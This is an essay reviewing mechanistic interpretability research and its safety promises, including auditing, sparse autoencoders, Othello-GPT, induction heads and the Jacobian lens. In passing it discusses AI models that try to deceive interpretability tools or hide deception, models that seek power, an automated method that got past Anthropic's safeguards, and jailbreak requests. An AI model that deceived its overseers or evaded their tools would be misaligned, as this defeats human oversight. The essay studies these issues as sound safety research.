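| Sparse dictionaries | Nobody knew which directions to look for | An autoencoder trained without labels should find features that the model uses |

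Linear representation is a borderline case, because the original claim about features includes the words "they correspond to directions". It belongs in the protective belt because researchers can drop it and keep the rest. *From Directions to Cones*, for instance, describes truth with several directions at once instead of one, but still treats truth as something the model represents.

All three hypotheses make new, testable predictions, so the revisions were at least theoretically progressive. But researchers who use sparse dictionaries have an easy excuse if a prediction fails. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If a dictionary lacks a concept, researchers can always reply that a larger one would include it. That reply is acceptable only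 if they say how large the dictionary would have to be.

### What researchers promised for safety

None of the three claims mentions safety. The promises about safety appear in essays and forum posts, mostly by the same few people.

The earliest detailed list is in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who posts as evhub. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views. It contains four benefits, in his order of importance:

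- **Auditing.** Developers inspect a model before releasing it, and start again if it has learned something dangerous.
- **Deliberate design.** Developers build models from an understanding of why they work, instead of by trial and error.
- **Feedback on process.** Developers train a model on how it reaches its answers as well as on the answers.
- **Microscope AI.** People train a model to make predictions, never let it act, and study its internals to learn what it has discovered about the world.

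Olah's team had a test for auditing called an auditing game, in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger added that auditing should help as long as the model is not trying to deceive the tools, a condition that excludes the case that most worries safety researchers. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan wrote that it would be good to learn how well the auditors had done since.

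Deliberate design can also be tested by whether it produces better models than automated search. Olah acknowledged in the comments that it was far behind. His team had studied a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curvature, and worked out where adding neurons might help. Someone else had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes and got a much better model.

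In June 2022, Hubinger published his own plan, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. It has eight levels and distinguishes best-case from worst-case understanding. Best-case understanding means explaining some chosen part of a model, while worst-case understanding means establishing whether a property, such as a plan to deceive, exists anywhere in it. Researchers reach the lowest level when they can explain most of the important parts of most models. At the sixth, they can train a non-deceptive model to have the worst-case properties they want without making their interpretability tools unreliable. Hubinger would then consider a solution to alignment "solidly within reach". At the eighth, they can remove deception from a model that is trying to hide it.

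He gave no dates, and conceded that it was "very unclear" what he meant by a level being really solved. He also pointed out that the tools at the fourth and fifth levels work only on models that are not deceptive, and that researchers cannot tell which models those are until they reach the seventh level. If a fourth-level tool found no problem, the result would therefore reassure only someone who already had another reason to trust the model.

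In *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023), Olah described the most ambitious goal, which was to establish safety claims such as "a model will never lie". No amount of ordinary testing can do this. Listing every feature of a model might give researchers a way to check all of its possible behaviour, but they would first have to solve superposition and make the methods work on very large models. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative and said it had "a significant chance of not working". He also thought that interpretability researchers would learn more by following their curiosity than by working backwards from safety goals. That may be good advice for a young science, but it makes it harder to notice if the research gradually drifts away from safety.

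Amodei was the first of these writers to give dates. In April 2025, he wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would provide an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. By this he meant a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Missing the 2027 date would not refute this forecast, because that date was a goal, not a prediction.

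The 2027 target is much easier to check than anything before it, but people could still argue about the result. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. Checking whether the tools detect "most model problems" requires a complete list of problems, which nobody has for a real model. Researchers could instead plant known faults in a set of models. If they planted 20 and investigators using interpretability tools found 11, the investigators would have found most of them, but few people would call the method reliable. Amodei also didn't specify whether the tools must find problems that other methods miss. If they don't have to, Anthropic could meet the target without making its models any safer than ordinary testing would.

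### Anthropic's 2026 goal and what became of it

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a goal with an earlier deadline, 1 October 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) publicly lists its safety goals, most with target dates, and its *Previous goals* (2026) archives those it has completed, changed or dropped. The February goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", was named after the document that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic would assess its models' behaviour with interpretability as well as other techniques, and aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had moderate confidence in the parts of the goal that involved interpretability and high confidence in the rest. It warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

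This is the best promise in the record because it has a date and names the alternative that interpretability must outperform. It is still loosely worded, since Anthropic promised only to "aim" and did not define what would count as a meaningful signal.

On 19 October 2026, eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. In its closing note, it described interpretability as an important part of its assessments and said that recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, all include evidence from it. These statements describe how much Anthropic uses interpretability, but not whether it revealed anything that behavioural tests did not, which was the question Anthropic had set in the goal. The system cards may contain the answer, but Anthropic did not state it when it closed the goal. It did admit to testing its alignment arguments less extensively than it had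 intended.

On the same day, Anthropic closed another goal very differently. It had promised to build an internal method for getting past its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic reported testing an automated system on 24 pairings of a question with a version of the safeguards. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. Outsiders have to take these figures on trust, but they can see what would have counted as failure. Successful break-ins are easier to count, though, than an interpretability tool's contribution is to judge.

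The Anthropic goals that took effect on 19 October include none for interpretability or any other alignment work while the company reconsiders which goals would be most useful. The public version omits some material, so staff may have targets that outsiders can't see. Anthropic says it tries not to weaken goals merely because it cannot meet them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that the company can change the contents at any time, so the arrangement rests on trust. Nothing in the archive shows that interpretability failed to meet the goal, but there was still no public verdict on the interpretability part after Anthropic's deadline passed.

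### Which of these promises could fail

| Kind | Promise | Date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and test | Signal beyond behavioural methods (Anthropic, 2026) | 1 October 2026 | Comparison with behavioural methods, without a threshold |
| Date and test | Reliable detection of most model problems (Amodei, 2025) | 2027 | Share of problems detected, without an agreed list |
| Date and test | "MRI for AI" (Amodei, 2025) | 2030–2035 | Check-up that finds a wide range of faults, without a threshold |
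| Test only | Auditing (Olah, in evhub, 2019) | None | Auditing game |
| Test only | Deliberate design (Olah, in evhub, 2019) | None | Better models than automated search produces |
| Test only | Eight levels of transparency (Hubinger, 2022) | None | A description of success for each level |
| Neither | Feedback on process; microscope AI (Olah, in evhub, 2019) | None | None |
| Neither | Proof that a model will never lie (Olah, 2023) | None | None |

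A promise with neither a date nor a test cannot fail. If nothing has come of it after five years, its supporters can say that the work needs longer. It also earns no credit when something good happens, which is less obvious but follows from the same probability theory as Bayes' rule. Let T be the hypothesis that the programme will deliver what it promises, and E some encouraging event. Then

P(T) = P(E) × P(T given E) + P(not E) × P(T given not E).

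Today's confidence in T must equal the average of what it would be after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If supporters would be just as confident without E, then P(T given not E) equals P(T), so P(T given E) must also equal P(T). These supporters therefore cannot consistently become more confident in T when E happens.

Vague promises make this worse because many events can pass for success. A field that produces hundreds of papers a year will probably produce at least one that looks useful for safety, whether or not the programme is progressing. Such a paper is therefore weak evidence of progress, like a probe's success on more sentences of the same kind.

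Even an open-ended promise loses credibility if nothing happens for long enough. How fast it should lose credibility depends on how soon success was likely, and the people making the promise haven't said. Olah, to his credit, presented his ideas as dreams rather than forecasts. They may be useful for choosing what to work on, but it would be a mistake to count later good news as their fulfilment.

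Promises with a test but no date are in a better position. Each auditing game, for example, has a result, and the auditors can lose. But without a deadline, researchers can put off the test or run it only when they expect to win.

Clear terms also protect researchers from their critics. Olah complained in 2019 that whenever his team made progress on image models, people replied that the approach would fail on language models, much larger models, or models that plan. He recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to understand image models at all, and he worried about critics "moving the goal post". Researchers can also change their own goals. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team has adopted "a more pragmatic vision". There may be good reasons for this change, but the earlier promises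 should still be judged as they were worded.

### Casper's scored forecasts

When a field's promises are vague, an outsider can make more precise forecasts. On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, a safety researcher and critic of the field, published ten forecasts about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper came out on 21 May, and he scored it against his forecasts the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). The table condenses the forecasts, and the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* preserves his wording.

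| What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a dictionary item look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Change the model's behaviour by adjusting hand-picked items | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through the autoencoder better than standard methods do | 20% | No |
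| Show that running a model through its autoencoder suppresses unforeseen abilities | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Use the autoencoder to detect unusual inputs without examples | 15% | No |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to the dictionary items | 10% | No |
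| Make arbitrary changes to the model, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No |

The paper achieved everything Casper had given a probability above 50%, and nothing else. He then scored it by adding 1 − p for each thing it achieved and subtracting p for each thing it did not, where p was the probability he had given. The score is therefore the actual number of successes minus the expected number. His probabilities add up to 3.74 and the paper achieved three, so it scored −0.74. He concluded that it had "underperformed expectations", and began to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability research was more about looking safe than being safe.

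The score is too small to support that conclusion. If the ten outcomes were independent and Casper's probabilities were right, the total would typically differ from 3.74 by about one, and all seven of the unlikely items would fail about a third of the time. The result he saw was the most likely one under those probabilities, with about a one in four chance. The outcomes are probably not independent, which makes one paper even weaker evidence.

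The exercise does support a narrower criticism. Casper had explained in advance that his three likely items had all been achieved in earlier research, and that none would show autoencoders to be competitive with other methods. The paper achieved only those three. One commenter asked whether its steering experiments weren't already a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic had chosen which changes to make after seeing what the autoencoder found, and had not compared the results with any other method. He accepted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an autoencoder takes a lot of computing power to train before anyone can use it. Another commenter thought it was important in itself to learn whether the method worked on a large model. That is a reasonable defence of the paper as science, but it doesn't settle whether the method is useful in practice.

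The forecasts were also Casper's, not Anthropic's, so the company broke no promise. A "No" in the table may mean Anthropic's researchers tried something and failed, or that they never tried it. Casper said the experiments on fine-tuning and on suppressing unforeseen abilities would not really be interpretability. He judged his own forecasts, which matters for items like the "useful type of task", where he had to decide what counted.

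Traders on the Manifold market bet on whether researchers, given another year, would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The deadline was 26 May 2025. Eight was a demanding target because it required at least five of the seven that Casper had thought unlikely. The market's creator presumed that nobody had reached it, allowed a short time for anyone to argue otherwise, and then resolved the market to No.

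## Predictions about how networks work, and how they fared

Casper forecast what one paper would achieve. Lakatos's test of novel predictions applies more directly to the field's claims about how networks work, because those claims follow from the field's assumptions and can prove false when researchers examine a network.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps, so a square can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games. The model received no information about the board or the rules, yet it learned to continue a game with a legal move 99.99% of the time.

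The model might have done this by learning which moves tend to follow which. To find out whether it kept track of the board instead, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the other colour, and the model's moves changed to suit the altered board.

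So the model had a representation of the board and used it. But the linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, and if that is right, the linear probes should have worked.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes do work on the Othello model if they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. The model predicts moves for both players, so it needs to represent which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *p* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then *m* = *c* × *p* is +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move. If the model stores *m* as a direction, recovering the colour requires computing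 *c* = *m* × *p*, and a linear probe can add numbers but cannot multiply two of them. Over a whole game, a disc with *m* = +1 is black only about half the time, so a linear probe for colour can learn little except which squares are empty.

Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" were more than 99% accurate in the later layers. Moving the activations along the "mine or theirs" direction changed the model's moves about as reliably as the nonlinear method had.

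This is the best-documented success of the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis came first, then a published result seemed to contradict it, and people who thought networks store information in any convenient form had no reason to expect a linear version. In Lakatos's story about the straying planet, this is like the astronomer seeing the new planet through his telescope.

The prediction was less risky than it looks, though, because the hypothesis didn't specify which labels would work. If "mine or theirs" had failed, researchers could have tried others, and they might never have concluded that the hypothesis was false. This objection is weaker because the successful labels were simple and the intervention confirmed them. Othello also has a complete list of squares to check, whereas nobody knows what the corresponding list would contain for a chatbot.

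### Universality and induction heads

Universality is the claim that similar features form in different networks. In 2020, the evidence for it consisted of anecdotes such as the curve detectors. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim more systematically by comparing versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that differed only in their random starting points. Across 100 million tokens of text, only 1–5% of neurons behaved much like some neuron in each of the other versions.

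That is a poor result for universality among neurons, though supporters can reply that neurons are the wrong units and that the underlying features might still be universal. The prediction is also not unique to mechanistic interpretability. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a neighbouring programme called learning mechanics, which tries to derive the overall course of training mathematically. They list common representations across models among the evidence for it, so a theorist with no interest in circuits might expect them too. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of neural networks and mechanistic interpretability the biology. They also insist on falsifiable quantitative predictions, which are still rare in interpretability.

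Induction heads provided a riskier test. An attention head is a component that moves information from one token to another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found heads in small models that work together to continue repeated text. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and now reaches "Mrs" again:

1. A head in an early layer has attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dalloway" carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
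2. A head in a later layer, the *induction head*, searches the earlier text for a token with a record matching the current token, "Mrs".
3. It finds "Dalloway" and makes that word more likely to come next.

The second step uses the result of the first, so the mechanism needs at least two layers.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it. They found that this ability improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed, but only in models with two or more layers. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its website for this research, Anthropic describes the abrupt change as previously unknown.

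The explanation then led to two predictions. If one-layer models lack the ability because their heads cannot tell which token came before another, changing the architecture to supply that information should give them the ability. The same change should make the improvement come earlier in deeper models. Olsson and colleagues built such models and saw both effects. Someone who thought the models were simply improving with more training would not have expected either.

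Olsson and colleagues' broader claim about induction heads in large models has held up less well. They acknowledged that most of their evidence from large models was correlational. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed different heads from 12 models and measured how well the models could still pick up a task from a few examples. Heads that encode the task mattered more than induction heads, especially in the larger models. Induction heads are a real mechanism, but they explain less of what large models do than Olsson and colleagues proposed.

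### Sparse dictionaries and their anomalies

Superposition led to the field's best-known prediction, that a sparse autoencoder should find dictionary items with one meaning each. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic on a one-layer model. Its 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 items, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language. On a 14-point scale of how well a rater could explain each neuron or item, the median neuron scored 0 and the median item scored 12.

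Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and again found many readable items. They also found that a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data exceeded roughly one divided by the number of items in use. If this holds generally, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion items in use. Templeton and colleagues derived this rule from their results rather than predicting it, but such a rule could stop researchers from excusing every missing concept by asking for a larger dictionary.

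Readable items were a clear success. Four other findings fit the original picture less well.

If a network has a fixed set of features, a large enough dictionary should find them, and enlarging it further should not change the items. Instead, items keep splitting as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues had one item for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, but a larger dictionary had three. Two were for different kinds of character, and the third puzzled them until they realised that it responded to strings that encode ordinary text. The split revealed something true about the model, but it also suggests that no dictionary size is the correct one.

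Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for items that detect a word's first letter. An item for words starting with S might activate on nearly all of them but not on "short", because a separate item for "short" already included the initial S. The autoencoder's training encourages this absorption because it favours fewer activations, and the "short" item alone uses one where both items would use two. A researcher who relied on the S item would have no warning that it missed some words.

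**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder never reproduces activations exactly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many outsiders missed this because papers reported the increase in loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the same improvement takes more computing power as a model gets better. Nanda agreed in a reply but warned that loss is difficult to convert accurately to computing power.

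**Features with several dimensions.** Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. A circle needs two dimensions, so a dictionary of single directions can only represent it in pieces.

### Which repairs predicted something new

The last anomaly led to the best repair. If a model uses a circle to represent the days of the week, it should be able to answer a question like "What is two days after Saturday?" by moving round the circle. Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle inside two models, and the answers changed accordingly. By allowing features to have several dimensions, researchers therefore learned something new about how models do arithmetic. This change also weakened the linear representation hypothesis, because "a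 feature is some simple shape" is a much less specific claim than "a feature is a direction".

Researchers usually attributed the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders to rare features that a larger autoencoder would capture. If so, larger autoencoders should succeed on many of the passages where smaller ones fail. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that larger ones mostly struggle with the same passages. The prediction largely failed, although rare features may account for some of the error.

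To reduce splitting and absorption, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed *Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls. The first few items must reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do so, and so on. This discourages broad items from leaving cases to narrow ones. Absorption fell, though accuracy also fell slightly. The repair worked as engineering, but it solved a problem that sparse autoencoders had created, which was also Lakatos's worry about Carnap's urns.

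*Parameter decomposition* is a more radical repair, because it divides up the network's parameters instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that splits the parameters into a sum of simple components, of which the network should need only a few for any given input. The components have to add up to the original network, so unlike autoencoders, the method leaves no unexplained remainder. It recovered the right mechanisms in several toy networks where the researchers already knew them.

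So far, this approach has avoided the old failures mostly because it was designed to. But it has produced one result that bears on superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD, a version of the method from the company Goodfire, found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP, the part of each language model layer that contains the neurons. If neurons were storing many extra features in superposition, one would expect more components than neurons. The method favours explanations with few components, which could have lowered the count, and Linsefors treats the result as only one of several reasons for her view.

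### Planning a rhyme

Some of the field's most interesting results were not predicted. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It might have written the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen the rhyme first and written the line to lead up to it.

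Anthropic's researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, according to a companion article, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different second line, ending in "habit".

This does not count as a successful prediction for the programme, because its members had predicted the opposite. But it shows that the methods can overturn their users' beliefs, which is evidence against the worry that researchers find only what they are looking for. The intervention that followed properly tested the new explanation, because suppressing the early "rabbit" activity should have made no difference if that activity had merely accompanied the first line without affecting the second.

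### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's main interpretability result of 2026 began with the global workspace theory from neuroscience. The theory holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and that people become aware of information when it enters a workspace that many other processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude.

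They started from activations that would make the model likely to say a particular word, now or later. Suppose *h* is the activation vector at some layer and position. A small change to *h* alters the final layer's activations at that position and at later ones. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian. Averaging it over positions and a thousand varied prompts gives a matrix *J* for each layer, and the *Jacobian lens* is

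lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)).

Here norm rescales the vector, *W* is the model's table for turning final activations into scores for each token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, on average. Averaging matters because a single prompt would mix up the model's general tendency to output words about a concept with how it was using the concept in that prompt.

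In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in the output.

Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of up to about 25 of them the *J-space*, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the J-space has a special role, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the representation of each of two concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside parts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside parts, adjusted to the same strength. When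 they swapped the outside parts and also stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space, the rate fell to zero.

That is a large difference, but the researchers built the lens from effects on the model's output, so some effect on its answers was almost guaranteed. Other results are better evidence because the lens's construction didn't ensure them. Changing "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space made the model misidentify the language of a passage and give "Bonjour" as its word for "hello", but it kept writing in Spanish. The J-space seems to be involved when the model has to reason about the language, but not when it routinely uses it. By Zahar's standard these findings can count as novel, since nobody used them to build the lens.

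It is harder to say whether anyone predicted these findings. The company invited outside experts to respond in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda, one of the contributors, had already suspected that such a space existed, because models can do multi-step sums without writing anything down and so must store the intermediate results somewhere. He was surprised that the output vocabulary is a good way of finding those results. He reproduced the main findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found the evidence for the space compelling. He also thought that the workspace theory had made useful predictions, but warned that it is easy to read too much into such comparisons after the results are in.

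The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, made one prediction before the result was known. In people, information enters awareness abruptly, and they proposed checking whether the same happens in the J-space. Later analyses found that the early layers represent ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, but the J-space quickly settles on one interpretation in later layers. Dehaene and Naccache marked the findings that arrived after their first draft, so readers can see the order. The result is encouraging, although any system that has to choose one answer might behave this way.

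Gurnee and colleagues made a more unusual prediction from their account. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original, uninterrupted situations, which the training had not covered directly. Teaching a model to talk about ethics might improve its behaviour for other reasons, so this result alone would be weak support for their account. But suppressing the new representations in the J-space largely undid the improvement, and a rival explanation would have to account for that too.

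This is one of the field's better recent predictions, but sparse autoencoders contributed little to it. The Jacobian lens refines the logit lens, an older and simpler tool that applies *W* directly to the activations. Gurnee and colleagues report that the logit lens finds much of the same structure, though less reliably in early layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a successor to the Jacobian lens that fits separate Jacobians to different groups of activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, but it is not a new test of the workspace account.

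### Were the neurons readable all along?

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and helped introduce superposition to the field. In October 2026, he said in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he had been wrong about superposition. He returned to their example of a car feature apparently stored among dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons read the car feature back out of this combination, but he now reports that none do. It was the only such circuit he and Olah ever showed, and he knows of no other that anyone has published.

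Cammarata thinks that neurons spread from one meaning to related meanings during training, which he calls *recursive generalisation*. One neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. The famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

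The two accounts disagree on several testable points. Some of the evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done through a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

| Question | If neurons are in superposition | If Cammarata is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens in a smaller network? | More unrelated things share a neuron | Each neuron covers a broader category | Broader categories, in versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes (Cammarata) |
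| Which meanings share a neuron? | Any that rarely occur together | Related ones | About 90% have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activations separately (Cammarata) |
| What does a neuron add to the output? | Often several unrelated concepts | Usually one | Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer (Shone and Dunlap) |

Shone and Dunlap's approach explains why neurons could have seemed harder to interpret than they are. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both a password-cracking program and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper), but the two seem unrelated until one looks at that contribution.

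Cammarata's figures are also far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer architectures. When he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

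The word "related" is the weak point, because people with enough ingenuity could connect almost any two topics. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. A researcher could check for this problem by mixing examples from two different neurons and counting how often raters still describe one job; if they usually do, the 90% figure means very little.

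A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of this difficulty by testing whether descriptions of neurons predict anything. It first lists three ways its claim could fail: individual neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, their strongest activations might be too varied for a short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when the neurons fire. The experiments used a version of Qwen that routes each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts.

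Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A second model, given only a written description of a neuron, predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages. A harder test replaced the neuron's real activations with token-by-token predictions. This reversed 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off that the team thought recoverable. The team also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were vague.

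inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how the first result varies with size and model family, using 23 open models. The researchers fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted the neurons that each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This does not contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job. It does mean that even a perfect dictionary of neurons would leave someone with hundreds of thousands of entries to read for every word.

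Other reactions were mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Money is also involved, which makes independent tests more valuable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

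testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one original reason for studying a model's mechanisms was to anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that correctly predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text might still fail there. The same is true of dictionary items, so this objection doesn't favour either side.

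### What would be left of the case for sparse autoencoders

If Cammarata is right, researchers lose their main reason for applying sparse autoencoders to neurons. They would be training a second, less accurate network to recover something they could read in the first. The success of *Towards Monosemanticity* would also be weaker evidence of superposition. An autoencoder might well produce readable items from readable neurons too, so finding readable items hardly helps decide between the two accounts.

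The case for using autoencoders elsewhere in a model would still hold. The *residual stream* is the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to, and it has far fewer dimensions than the layers writing to it have neurons in total. Linsefors expects overlapping directions there because the need for compression is much greater. *Scaling Monosemanticity* took its activations from the residual stream, so Cammarata's argument about neurons does not directly apply to it.

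The residual stream also complicates reading circuits directly from neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that squeezing many features through it produces *interference weights*, which are useless or even harmful connections between features. Two components that never work together can therefore appear strongly connected. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model so that they could identify these connections and measure their effects. If large models have many of them, researchers could understand every neuron and still misread how the neurons combine.

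Dropping superposition among neurons would leave the hard core intact, because features and circuits would still exist, and researchers could find more of them without an autoencoder. But supporters of universality could no longer dismiss the 1–5% result for GPT-2 by saying that neurons are the wrong units, although they could still argue that the old model's architecture caused it. Cammarata's new account would have to explain why such readable neurons differ so much between versions of the same model.

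The 90% figure itself should soon face an outside test. At the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to check it.

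## Tests against simpler methods and against random networks

Researchers report many of the field's successes as scores, such as the accuracy of the Othello probes or the readability ratings of dictionary items. How much such a score proves depends on two comparisons. The more elaborate method is unnecessary if a simpler baseline scores as well. And if the score hardly drops in a null control, where there is nothing to find, the method would probably have produced it whatever the network had learned.

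A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A sparse autoencoder might find real structure that a probe could also find with much less compute. A probe might outperform every other method at a task by detecting something that was already in the text before the network processed it. Comparisons with simpler methods matter most for judging safety benefits, and comparisons with random networks matter most for judging scientific progress.

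### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of sparse autoencoders and linear probes. The task was to tell whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, was harmful. Some of the requests contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safeguards.

The team expected linear probes to do better on requests like those in the training data, because the probes learn directly from labelled examples, but it expected sparse autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its examples. A probe limited to a few items from the autoencoder's dictionary, each standing for a concept such as danger or violence, should have less opportunity to do so.

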